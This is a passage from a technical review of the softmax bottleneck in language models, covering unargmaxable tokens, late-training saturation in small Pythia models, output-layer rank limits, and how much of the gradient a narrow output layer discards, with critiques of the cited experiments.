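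None of the seven language models, which included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. The quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average for these models. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, and all 13 were among the 32 Helsinki NLP models, which have a width of 512. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". Both stems were rare by-products of how the tokenizer splits words, and the models could write the same text in other ways.

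Narrowness alone does not explain the 13 cases. Random output vectors for 10,000 tokens should leave no token unargmaxable once the width exceeds about 30, and the other 111 translation models had none, although some were only 256 wide. Some of these narrow models were students, trained to imitate larger teachers, and their tokens were easier to put first than those of teachers with a width of 1,024. Three Chinese–English models that differed only in the random starting point of training had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact method. Rare tokens were generally the hardest to put first. Grivas and colleagues therefore found that limited width makes unargmaxable tokens possible, but that they are uncommon and result from the geometry a model learns.

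Being able to put each token first is also a much weaker property than being able to produce every ordering. With four tokens and two coordinates, only 12 of the 24 possible orderings can occur. The number depends on the width and the vocabulary size, and the learned weights determine which orderings are missing. In a real model, most of the missing orderings would differ from the available ones only among unlikely tokens.

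### Where unlikely tokens matter

Errors among unlikely tokens affect the training loss even when greedy decoding never reveals them. Suppose ten tokens share 95% of the true probability equally, and the other 5% is spread evenly over the rest of a vocabulary of 50,304. With random output vectors and the shortest suitable hidden state, a model could get the ten likely tokens right. At a width of 768, it would typically multiply or divide the probability of each unlikely token by about 4, which would raise perplexity by about 5%. At a width of 4,096, the factor would be about 1.8 and the increase about 0.8%. These figures are only illustrative, because real probability is not spread evenly over the unlikely tokens and a trained model can learn regularities among them.

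Random sampling also exposes the errors. In the same example, a program that samples from the full distribution picks an unlikely token about once in 20 steps, and the distorted probabilities determine which one. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that cutting off the tail before sampling hides the problem.

Zucchet and colleagues tested the role of width using text whose true distribution they knew. They generated the text from the statistics of three-word sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and trained small transformers on it. When several next words were plausible, the models gave too much probability to words that never followed in the true distribution. The errors grew with the number of plausible words, even among contexts that appeared equally often in training. Widening the hidden state substantially improved predictions in these ambiguous contexts but made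 almost no difference where only one word could follow. Adding parameters improved predictions about equally in both kinds of context. So width helped where the theory predicts it should, even though these models fell well short of what their output layers could in principle express.

They saw the same link between ambiguity and error when they compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B on ordinary text. That comparison is weaker evidence about width, because the models differ in many other ways and the larger one is only a proxy for the true distribution.

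Godey and Artzi take the results on likely tokens as a reason to look for the bottleneck's harm in training instead. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites Basri and Jacobs among the work showing that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice. These readings are compatible, since even a high limit on how many probabilities a model can set restricts what it can express.

How much the rank limit matters for token-preference effects depends largely on how likely the affected tokens are. When a prompt asks for a favourite animal, the 18 animals in Velmurugan's experiment may well be among the likely answers. The estimates in the table leave room for 18 tokens even at a width of 768, so a shortage of coordinates does not force their probabilities to move together. But making "owl" more likely could also raise the probability of a number from one in ten million to one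 in a million, and the results on likely tokens do not rule this out. With random output vectors, such side effects should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ on a logarithmic scale. A model could still remove any particular side effect by controlling that number's probability along with those of the likely tokens, but it could not do this for the whole vocabulary at once.

The rank limit constrains small models more in contexts with dozens of plausible continuations, and it should also make them distort the probabilities of unlikely tokens more. Neither problem should often stop a model with a hidden dimension of several hundred from ranking the right token first. If such a model frequently gets the top token wrong, the more likely causes are the geometry it has learned, the difficulty of training it, or weaknesses in the layers before the output layer.

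## The view that small models decline in training because they are narrow

Some small language models get worse as training continues, and Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that the softmax bottleneck is responsible. They studied models of that time, mainly the Pythia suite, and concluded that models with fewer than about 1,000 coordinates tend to develop degenerate vectors late in training and perform worse as a result. The theorems about likely tokens do not rule this out, because they concern what a narrow model could express, not what training does to it.

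### Saturation in the Pythia models

*Saturation* is a drop in performance late in pretraining, followed by a plateau. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens and saved 154 checkpoints of each, so later researchers could see when each model performed best. Godey and colleagues measured the loss of these checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile, the collection of English text used to train the models. In models of up to 410M parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose before training ended.

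Pythia-160M also got worse on standard tests:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38% |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Perplexity on it rose by a third, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. So the model gave the right word a lower probability on average but still ranked it first almost as often.

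To judge how far the small models fell short of what their size should allow, Godey and colleagues used a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $T$:

$$L(N,T) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}} + E$$

They fitted $A = 119.09$ and $\alpha = 0.246$ to Pythia models with 410M parameters or more, and took $B = 410.7$, $\beta = 0.28$ and $E = 1.69$ from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling work. They then extended the curve to the smaller models. The final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than the curve predicted, and the best checkpoints about 4% worse, so only about half of the 8% comes from the late decline. Some shortfall at the best checkpoints is normal, because the learning rate had not yet finished its planned decrease.

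The 8% also depends on constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate that fit, estimated $B$ at about 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard error of 1,293. The change in $B$ has less effect than its size suggests, because a larger $\beta$ can offset it. At 300 billion tokens, the last two terms of the formula add up to about 1.94. Changing that total by 0.1 and refitting the rest would move the prediction for a 70M model by 1% to 2%. The fall from each model's own best checkpoint does not depend on the formula, so it is firmer evidence of saturation.

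### Crowded hidden states and a collapsing output layer

Godey and colleagues next computed the average cosine similarity of hidden states at every layer in the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma model families. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent, in both large and small models. In the last layer, however, hidden states were either spread almost evenly or crowded into a narrow cone, with little in between. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160M parameters or fewer had a crowded last layer.

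In the small Pythia models, the average cosine similarity in the last layer rose suddenly at around the point in training when performance on Wikipedia text began to fall. The models never seemed to recover fully.

The output layer changed at roughly the same time. In models with fewer than 410M parameters, its singular values gradually became nearly equal, then the largest abruptly became far larger than the rest. In the larger models, the singular values were more stable and showed no clear trend.

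Godey and colleagues tracked this with a measure they call *singular entropy*. It converts the singular values into proportions $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and measures how far these are from being equal:

$$H_{\text{sing}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln(d\,p_i)$$

Despite the name, a higher singular entropy means a more concentrated distribution. Other researchers report the *effective rank*, which equals $d\,e^{-H_{\text{sing}}}$. Four singular values of 1 give a singular entropy of 0 and an effective rank of 4. Raising one of them to 10 gives a singular entropy of 0.59 and an effective rank of 2.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

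Equal singular values do not by themselves show that a layer is full, so the sequence need not mean that training brings every available direction into use and the layer fails once none are left. Without any training, a random matrix with the dimensions of Pythia-160M's output layer has singular values that all lie within about 13% of their mean. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, make a similar point about layers that keep a high effective rank while holding little useful information.

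### How many dimensions prediction needs

If narrowness is the problem, there should be a width below which the output layer starts to limit performance. Godey and colleagues looked for this width in Pythia models of several sizes and in Llama-7B. They froze everything below the output layer and replaced the output layer with a product $W = AB$ of rank at most $r$, where $A$ is $V \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times d$. They trained $A$ and $B$ on about 150 million tokens from the Pile, choosing a learning rate for each $r$.

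Performance became noticeably worse once $r$ fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The layers underneath were frozen, so the hidden states were the same at every $r$, and the loss must come from the output layer. This is the paper's best evidence that a narrow output layer hurts performance.

The threshold may nevertheless be too high for a model that is narrow from the start. The thinner layer receives only the $r$ numbers in $Bh$, which are a linear summary of a hidden state that the model developed for a full-width output layer. A model of width $r$ can learn to compute whichever $r$ numbers are most useful to its own output layer, and these need not be a linear summary of a wider hidden state. The decline is also gradual, and 1,000 is only the point where it becomes visible on a graph. That figure comes from models with vocabularies of roughly 30,000 and 50,000 tokens,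 well below Qwen3's 151,936.

Godey and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of text without a neural network. They used 5-gram models, which count how often each token follows each sequence of four tokens. The counts give a matrix with one row per four-token context, and each row holds the next-token probabilities for that context. The singular values of this matrix determine the smallest relative error that any matrix of rank $d$ can achieve in approximating it:

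$$\text{W-error}(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i>d} \sigma_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

They repeated the calculation with two tokenizers and three collections of text: film reviews, Wikipedia articles and the Pile. Halving the error took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000, which is more than even Llama-3.1-70B has (8,192).

These numbers overstate the width a language model needs. The rank theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns the logarithms of the probabilities, but the 5-gram matrix holds the probabilities themselves, and the two can have very different ranks. Suppose a different token is certain to come next in each of 50,000 contexts. The matrix of probabilities then has 50,000 equal singular values, and its best rank-2 approximation has a relative error of 99.998%. Yet a model of width 2 can reproduce all these distributions as closely as desired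 by placing its output vectors around a circle.

Counting pushes estimates from real text towards this extreme, because a four-token context that occurs only once gets a row with all the probability on a single token, even if many other tokens could have followed. The 5-gram estimate therefore supports the claim that next-token distributions vary in many ways more strongly than the claim that a model needs 10,000 coordinates to predict them.

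### From approximation error to loss

Godey and colleagues give a theoretical argument connecting the singular values to the training loss. They imagine ideal hidden states with infinitely many coordinates, and the output matrix $W^*$ that achieves the lowest loss on them. They then ask how much higher the loss would have to be with $W_d^*$, the best matrix of rank $d$.

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which also gives the W-error, puts the nearest matrix of rank $d$ at a distance of $\sqrt{\sum_{i>d} \sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_i$ are now the singular values of $W^*$. A small change to $W^*$ changes the loss by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change. And $W_d^*$ has by definition a loss at least as low as that of the nearest matrix. Together these give, as $d$ approaches $V$,

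$$\mathcal{L}(W_d^*) - \mathcal{L}(W^*) = O\!\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=d+1}^{V} \sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Godey and colleagues admit that this bound is weak. They know of no reason why the matrix nearest to $W^*$ should also have the lowest loss, so the true gap could be much smaller than the bound. They also accept that a critic could call ideal hidden states ill-defined.

The result describes what happens as the width approaches the vocabulary size, but the width of Pythia-160M is only 1.5% of its vocabulary size. It is also an upper bound, so it limits how much harm a narrow layer can do but doesn't establish that there is any. The bound that Finlayson and colleagues use does guarantee a minimum error, but in the log-probabilities, not the loss.

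Godey and colleagues compared the performance of the rank-limited layers they had trained for Pythia-1B with the W-error for the model's original output matrix at the same rank. In practice, performance began to suffer only when the W-error exceeded about 0.6. At that point, the best approximation of the original matrix misses more than a third of the sum of its squared singular values.

### Whether narrowness causes the decline

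Evidence that a narrow output layer hurts performance does not show that it makes a model deteriorate during training, because the model's width stays the same throughout. Pythia-160M reached a LAMBADA perplexity of 24.6 at its best checkpoint with 768 coordinates, so having only 768 coordinates cannot be what prevents it from reaching that perplexity at the end of training. The rank limit sets a lower bound on the loss, but something else must move a model away from that bound after it has come closer. The cause must lie in the training process, where Godey and Artzi later looked for it.

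The timing of the collapse makes a connection plausible, but it cannot show which change causes the other, or whether a third factor causes both. Nor do the loss and the vectors change in exactly the same models:

| Model | Width | Layers | Learning rate | Late rise in loss | Crowded last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 6 | 0.0010 | yes | yes |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 0.0006 | yes | yes |
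| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 | 0.0003 | yes | no |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 0.0003 | none reported | no |

In Pythia-410M the loss rises without any crowding in the last layer, so crowding cannot be the only cause of a late rise. The 410M model is also a borderline case, since its width is just above the threshold of 1,000 and its decline is mild. The decline in small Pythia models is not an accident of one run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, most of all in the smallest models.

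Two of the ten 410M runs were unstable, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. The singular values of their weights also changed abruptly, which van der Wal and colleagues compare to the pattern in small models. The resemblance is loose, since in these runs the singular values first became more spread out and then sharply less so as accuracy fell. Still, unstable training can disrupt a model's singular values at a width where most runs are stable.

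The table also shows why comparing Pythia models cannot isolate the effect of width. From 70M to 410M, the width doubles, the number of layers quadruples and the learning rate falls by 70%. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) tries to separate width from depth by fitting a term for each to the losses of Pythia models. By its estimates, the width term falls from about 1.05 to 0.53 between 70M and 410M, and the depth term falls from about 1.21 to 0.30. If the assumed formula is right, more of the improvement comes from the extra layers than from the extra width. These estimates concern the general level of the loss, not its late rise, but they show how easily one could mistake an effect of depth for an effect of width.

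Comparing model families comes closer to testing the effect of width. Biderman and colleagues list OPT-125M as having the same architecture as Pythia-160M and the same number of parameters outside the token matrices. Godey and colleagues found strong crowding in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but not in that of OPT-125M. They could not check GPT-2 or OPT-125M for saturation, because only Pythia had enough public checkpoints in this size range. They say their results do not imply that all small models saturate.

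### Retraining at the same width

Two groups have since trained new models of the same width and found that the collapse is avoidable. Kulkarni and colleagues built a model in the style of OLMo, another open model family, with the configuration of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. The architectures differed only in how each layer was arranged. Pythia models run the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel on the same input, while the OLMo version runs the feed-forward part on the result of the attention part, as most transformers do. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training while the effective rank of its output layer dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo version.

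Narrowness is therefore not enough to make a model decline. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel arrangement causes the decline. Biderman and colleagues had used it at every size for consistency, although developers generally advised against it below 6 billion parameters. A single matched pair of models cannot establish that the arrangement is the cause, and Biderman and colleagues found that their models performed as well as OPT models of equal size despite using it.

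Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14M model whose effective rank fell substantially while its loss did not rise. They conclude that a low effective rank does not by itself cause saturation. This second result is less convincing, because the model trained in small batches on only 8 billion tokens, whereas the small Pythia models had seen more than 20 billion before their accuracy dropped.

In their wider set of 108 models, with 4M to 75M parameters outside the token matrices, the effective rank depended on training settings. It rose with larger batches and with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. The 4M and 8M models did best with weak weight decay, which lowered their effective rank. A collapsed output layer did hurt performance when the researchers stored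 the weights at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory. Some 4M models that had performed well then became much worse. Batch size is an unlikely explanation for Pythia's collapse, since the small Pythia models trained with batches four to eight times the usual size.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, kept the Pythia architecture and changed the order of the training data. They trained models of 14M to 410M parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. With random order, they reproduced the late rise in loss, and the singular entropy of the output layer rose sharply in models of up to 160M. The singular entropy did not spike with any of the three sorted orders. At 410M, the order made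 little difference to the singular entropy.

Sorting also changes which sources a model sees at which stage. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, puts much of the computer code early and much of the ordinary web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore cannot tell whether the difficulty of the text or its source prevents the spike. Reversing the order by verb variety made the singular entropy rise earlier and higher, but it still ended well below its level with random order. So the benefit does not depend entirely on putting easy text first, but the order of the data did affect whether the same architecture collapsed.

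These experiments do not rule out the weaker claim that a narrow output layer makes a model vulnerable to collapse and some other factor triggers it. Elgaar and Amiri interpret their results this way. The absence of a spike in the 410M model is consistent with their interpretation, but it is equally consistent with the model's greater depth or lower learning rate having protected it.

The attention and feed-forward layers of small Pythia models also behave differently from those of larger ones. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) measured how closely the outputs of these layers at each checkpoint resembled their final state, on a scale where 1 means the same up to rotation and overall scaling. A fifth of the way through training, the average was 0.7 for attention and 0.8 for feed-forward layers in Pythia-2.8B, but only about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models.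 The effective rank of the later layers also tended to keep falling in the smaller models. A poor output layer could cause this by passing poor gradients to the layers below, but instability in those layers could also cause the output layer to deteriorate. The paper describes its evidence as purely correlational.

The right remedy depends on why small models decline. Godey and colleagues considered making small models wider and shallower but thought this unpromising, because earlier work had found depth important for performance. They suggested trying more expressive output layers, such as the mixture of softmaxes, in small models trained on large datasets. If arranging the layers differently or reordering the data is enough to prevent the decline, developers could leave the output layer unchanged. The smaller but steadier loss in performance from a rank below 1,000 would remain.

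The same distinction matters for token-preference effects, and researchers could use the saved Pythia checkpoints to test which cause is responsible. If a shortage of coordinates causes these effects, they should be about as strong in Pythia-160M at its best checkpoint as at the end of training, because the model's width doesn't change. If degenerate vectors cause them, they should change abruptly when the output layer collapses.

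## The view that the output layer mainly harms learning

Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer harms a model mainly during training. Every correction to the layers below must pass backwards through $W$, and they measured that only a small part of it gets through. They consider this a problem even for models whose hidden states have several thousand coordinates. Their experiments show that the output layer restricts what each training step can do, but how much this slows learning is less clear.

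### What reaches the layers below

During training, a model changes its parameters step by step in directions that lower the loss. It finds these directions from the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity. For a single prediction, the gradient with respect to the logits has $V$ coordinates. It equals the predicted probabilities $p$ minus a vector $y$ that is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The layers below the output layer can affect the logits only through $h$, so they receive

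$$\nabla_h = W^\top \nabla_z = W^\top (p - y)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 128,256 numbers into 4,096.

Suppose the toy model with four tokens has a hidden state $h$ of (1, 2) and the next token is "cat". The middle column below shows the change in logits that would lower the loss fastest, $y - p$. The last column shows the change that results when $h$ moves against its gradient, by (−0.98, 0.22).

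| Token | Fastest change in the logits | Change produced by moving $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| owl | −0.57 | −0.76 |
| seven | −0.21 | −1.96 |
| cat | +0.79 | +0.22 |
| the | −0.01 | +0.98 |

The logit of "cat" rises, but the logit of "the" rises more than four times as much. If the step is small enough, the loss still falls, because the logits of the likely competitors, "owl" and "seven", fall relative to that of "cat".

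### Why an update cannot follow the full gradient

The logits for all contexts form the matrix $HW^\top$. If a training step turns $H$ into $H'$ and $W$ into $W'$, the logits change by

$$H'W'^\top - HW^\top$$

Each product has rank at most $d$, so the change has rank at most $2d$.

The gradient usually has a far higher rank. Suppose a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 25%, and three contexts each have only one possible next token, different for each context. The gradient's row for each context has −0.75 for the token that comes next and 0.25 for each of the others. In the columns for the three tokens that occur, the negative entry in each row is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, 0.75 against 0.5. A square matrix with this property always has full rank, so the gradient has rank 3, but a model of width 1 could change its logits only by a matrix of rank at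 most 2.

Godey and Artzi prove more generally that if $k$ different tokens each appear as the only observed continuation of some context, the matrix of prediction errors has rank at least $k$, or $V - 1$ if $k = V$. For example, "earth" might be the only observed continuation of "down to". Nearly every context in a batch of real text occurs only once, so it has a single observed continuation. In Pythia models, the measured rank of the gradient approached $V$ as the batches grew.

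This mismatch is less damaging than it looks. The limit of $2d$ also applies to the total change over a training run, because the logits have rank at most $d$ at both the start and the end. It therefore rules out only changes that lead to logits the model cannot express, which the rank theorem of Yang and colleagues already excluded. Any separate harm to learning must come from slower progress towards logits that the model can express. Godey and Artzi acknowledge that their theory shows some compression is inevitable but not how severe it is.

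The gradient's singular values are also very unequal. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient, but reproducing 99.9% of it took up to 30,000 directions in a batch of 500,000 tokens.

A more expressive output layer, such as a mixture of softmaxes, would not remove the restriction, because the gradient with respect to $h$ has only $d$ coordinates, whatever function turns $h$ into logits.

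### How much of the gradient the output layer discards

To measure how much of the gradient is lost, Godey and Artzi split the logit gradient into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the space of logit changes that $W$ can produce. The other becomes zero when multiplied by $W^\top$, so it never reaches the layers below. On 10,000 web documents, the norm (length) of the discarded part was 95–99% of the full gradient's norm in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. This percentage fell as width grew relative to vocabulary size.

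Discarding 95% of the gradient's length leaves 31% of it, and discarding 99% leaves 14%, rather than 5% and 1%, because the lengths of perpendicular parts combine by Pythagoras' theorem. This agrees with the cosine similarities of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the full gradient and the part that passes. The two measurements are essentially equivalent, since the cosine equals the fraction of the length that passes.

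The shape of the output layer explains most of the loss. In October 2026 the same two researchers reported in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that a trained output layer discards about as much as a random matrix of the same shape. A random matrix keeps on average a fraction $d/V$ of the squared length, which gives these estimates:

| Model dimensions | $V/d$ | Norm discarded | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
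| Qwen3-0.6B | 148.4 | 99.7% | 8% |
| Pythia-160M | 65.5 | 99.2% | 12% |
| Pythia-410M | 49.1 | 99.0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3 | 98.4% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7 | 96.8% | 25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.3 | 95.9% | 28% |

This estimate depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to width, whereas width alone was the better predictor of how many likely tokens a model can represent.

Training does little to improve the match between $W$ and the gradient. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of the gradient that $W$ discards rose slightly over the first few billion tokens, stayed almost constant for most of training and fell slightly near the end. A matrix chosen to fit the main directions of the gradient could keep much more. But the best directions for one batch may not suit the next, and $W$ also has to score tokens.

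Godey and Artzi also examined the remaining gradient in Llama-3.1-70B. The coordinate for the correct token kept its sign and the few largest coordinates shrank, while the coordinates for unlikely tokens became noisier. They then looked at how GPT-2 models predicted individual tokens in the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the correct token was "Wayne", the remaining gradient also favoured "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". For "May" it favoured "Might" and "Mayhem", and for "1907" it favoured nearby years but also fragments such as "metry" and "amon". The overall pattern was similar across GPT-2 sizes.

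A training step on one token can therefore make apparently unrelated tokens more likely, so this could be a source of token-preference effects. But training on other text can correct these side effects, and the examples do not show that any of them remain in the finished model.

### Whether the discarded part would have helped

The discarded part of the logit gradient $p-y$ consists of logit changes that no change in $h$ could produce while $W$ stays fixed. The layers below still receive $W^\top(p-y)$, the exact gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The output layer's update uses all $V$ coordinates of $p-y$, because each token's output vector changes according to that token's error.

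Training can succeed even when the output layer discards a large share of the error. When $h$ is the best possible for a fixed $W$, Ganea and colleagues' result about average output vectors means that $W^\top(\hat{p} - p^*) = 0$. The output layer would then discard 100% of the average remaining error, yet no change to the layers below could improve the prediction. The discarded share alone therefore cannot measure lost learning, although this case is probably not the main reason for the measured 95–99%, since the share hardly changes during training.

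Some of the gradient is also noise, and discarding that noise does no harm. Suppose two tokens each have a true probability of 50% and the model predicts exactly that. The gradient from each example still pushes the model towards whichever token occurred, although these pushes cancel out on average. Godey and Artzi's proof that small batches have high-rank gradients near the end of training relies on this difference between a spread-out prediction and a single observed token.

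Their more direct test compared two ways of changing the logits by the same amount on a batch of 1,024 tokens. One moved the logits along their own gradient, and the other moved them in the direction they take when the hidden states follow their gradient. The second reduced the loss by orders of magnitude less, though the gap was smaller in wider models. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same width, gave almost identical curves, so the inefficiency seems to depend on width rather than overall size. However, the researchers measured the loss on the same batch that supplied the gradient, so part of the gain from changing the logits directly came from fitting tokens that occurred by chance. The test does not show how much faster a model would learn to predict new text.

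### Eight models with the same layers

In their most informative experiment, Godey and Artzi varied the rank of the output layer and kept the rest of the model the same. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. Each had six layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. The rank started at 32 and doubled with each model, up to 4,096.

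The training curves were ordered by rank, with consistent gaps between them. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth as many tokens as that model used. The final results for six of the eight models follow. Accuracies are averaged over six tests, and the weighted average counts some tests more than others.

| Rank | Weighted accuracy | Unweighted accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) |
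|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.37% | 42.03% | 406.6 |
| 128 | 44.93% | 46.27% | 73.2 |
| 512 | 47.72% | 49.23% | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.52% | 50.37% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 48.86% | 50.51% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 49.41% | 50.77% | 37.3 |

Godey and Artzi cite the gap of 0.55 percentage points in the weighted average between ranks 2,048 and 4,096 as evidence that the bottleneck matters even in wide models. The gap in the unweighted average is only 0.26 points. After 5 billion tokens, the rank-2,048 model had been slightly ahead on both averages. With only one training run per rank, a difference this small could be due to chance.

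The 16-fold difference also comes from a comparison with a rank far below the width of any model discussed here. Rank 1,024 is more realistic, since it matches the width of Pythia-410M and Qwen3-0.6B. The rank-4,096 model passed the rank-1,024 model's final weighted accuracy somewhere between 5 and 8.5 billion tokens, so it was 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast on that measure.

More importantly, the experiment cannot separate harm to learning from limited expressiveness, because reducing the rank restricts both the gradient passed back and the distributions the model can produce. The rank-32 model may have been approaching the lowest loss its rank allowed, in which case longer training would have made the speed ratio larger. Performance also fell when Godey and colleagues reduced the rank of the output layer above frozen layers. A poorer gradient to those layers cannot explain the drop, because they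 were no longer learning. A clearer test would give every model the same full-rank output layer and restrict only the gradient that passes back through it.

### A language that is easy to express but hard to learn

Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang to separate the two kinds of harm. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated throughout, so after the first symbol a model only has to repeat the previous one. Two coordinates are enough to do this almost perfectly with any vocabulary size.

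They trained transformers of width 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. As the vocabulary grew, learning became harder and more sensitive to the learning rate. For the largest vocabularies, no learning rate they tried worked properly. When generating samples, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol correctly, while the one with 131,072 produced mostly unrelated symbols. Tying the input and output matrices made little difference.

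This shows that being able to express a solution does not guarantee learning it. It does not show that the discarded gradient caused the failure, because the number of examples per symbol fell as the vocabulary grew:

| Vocabulary | Tokens per symbol | Sequences per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 40,000 | about 625 |
| 131,072 | about 300 | about 5 |

Godey and Artzi cite the 300 occurrences of each symbol as evidence that the data was sufficient. But these are repeats within only about five sequences, and the model has to learn an input vector and an output vector for every symbol. All the models also had the same width. Keeping the number of sequences per symbol constant, or varying the width with a fixed vocabulary, would separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of scarce data.

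### Opposed gradients in small models

Another line of research also looks for the cause of poor performance in the training process. Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, split the correction to the hidden state into a pull towards the correct token $t$ and a push away from the others:

$$-\nabla_h = (1 - p_t)\,w_t \;-\; \sum_{j \neq t} p_j w_j$$

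In small Pythia models, the two parts became almost exactly opposed around when the models saturated. Both grew very large while their sum did not. This happened later in larger models, and not at all in those that did not saturate.

They also compared tokens of different frequencies. Predictions of the most common tokens stopped improving after a few thousand steps in models of every size. Predictions of the rarest tokens got worse, with their probability falling to roughly one in ten million. Small and large models differed on tokens of medium frequency, where large models kept improving but small ones stopped midway through training.

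The opposition may be a symptom of crowded output vectors. Adding (3, 3) to every output vector in the toy model changes neither the probabilities nor the total correction to $h$, but when "cat" is the correct token, the cosine between pull and push goes from −0.50 to −0.98 and the pull becomes five times as long. Output vectors that drift in a common direction would produce the same pattern without harming learning. Mircea and colleagues do not determine the cause, and their poster lists as an unanswered question whether output layers hold back learning.

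Saturation starts suddenly, so a constant loss of gradient cannot explain it by itself. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo version of Pythia-14M that did not decline, although its dimensions imply about the same loss of gradient as the original.

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier slowdown. They trained models with 14M to 472M parameters, and the loss fell quickly for about 5,000 steps, then much more slowly. After this point, doubling the steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. The published loss curves of OLMo 1B and 7B show the same slowdown.

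Their explanation is that progress on some tokens increasingly came at the expense of others. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$, they measure the cancellation as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

$D$ is 0 when the loss on every token moves in the same direction, and 1 when decreases on some tokens exactly offset increases on others. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which reduced overall progress by a factor of ten. The average change per token also shrank, but this reduced progress by a factor of only 1.5.

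Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues suggest that more parameters give a model more ways to improve on several tokens at once. Their larger models were deeper as well as wider, and the gradients they measured came from the whole network. The findings therefore support the idea that small models are held back by how they learn, but do not show that the output layer is responsible.

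### Attempts to get around the output layer

If discarding part of the gradient slows training, recovering some of it should help. Godey and Artzi tried three changes in preliminary experiments: encouraging the columns of $W$ to be perpendicular, penalizing updates that differed from the full logit gradient, and using feedback alignment, which passes errors back through fixed random weights instead of $W$. All three slowed training. They conclude that the output layer needs to be redesigned. But the changes may also have failed because the discarded gradient contains little that would help, and Godey and Artzi give no measurements from these experiments that would distinguish the two explanations.

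*Copy-Paste Language Models* keeps the ordinary output layer and adds a *copy head*, which can predict the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text and copying the token there. At position $t$, the copy head scores only $t$ positions instead of $V$ tokens, so it compresses the gradient much less. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary output layer discarded more than 99% of the gradient's norm, while the copy head kept up to 85% at early positions.

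Adding the copy head to this model lowered its perplexity from 16.33 to 15.83, averaged over three training runs, and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters also improved. The larger models improved even on tokens they were very unlikely to copy, which suggests that the layers underneath had learned more.

Godey and Artzi ran two experiments on the 135M model, with one run per variant, to test where the gain came from. In one, they stopped gradients from the copy head reaching the layers below, and only about a quarter of the improvement remained. In the other, they trained models on bytes instead of tokens. With 257 possible symbols and a width of 576, the output layer was no longer a bottleneck, and the copy head brought no benefit. The byte model still copied about as often as the token model, so an unused copy head cannot explain the lack of benefit.

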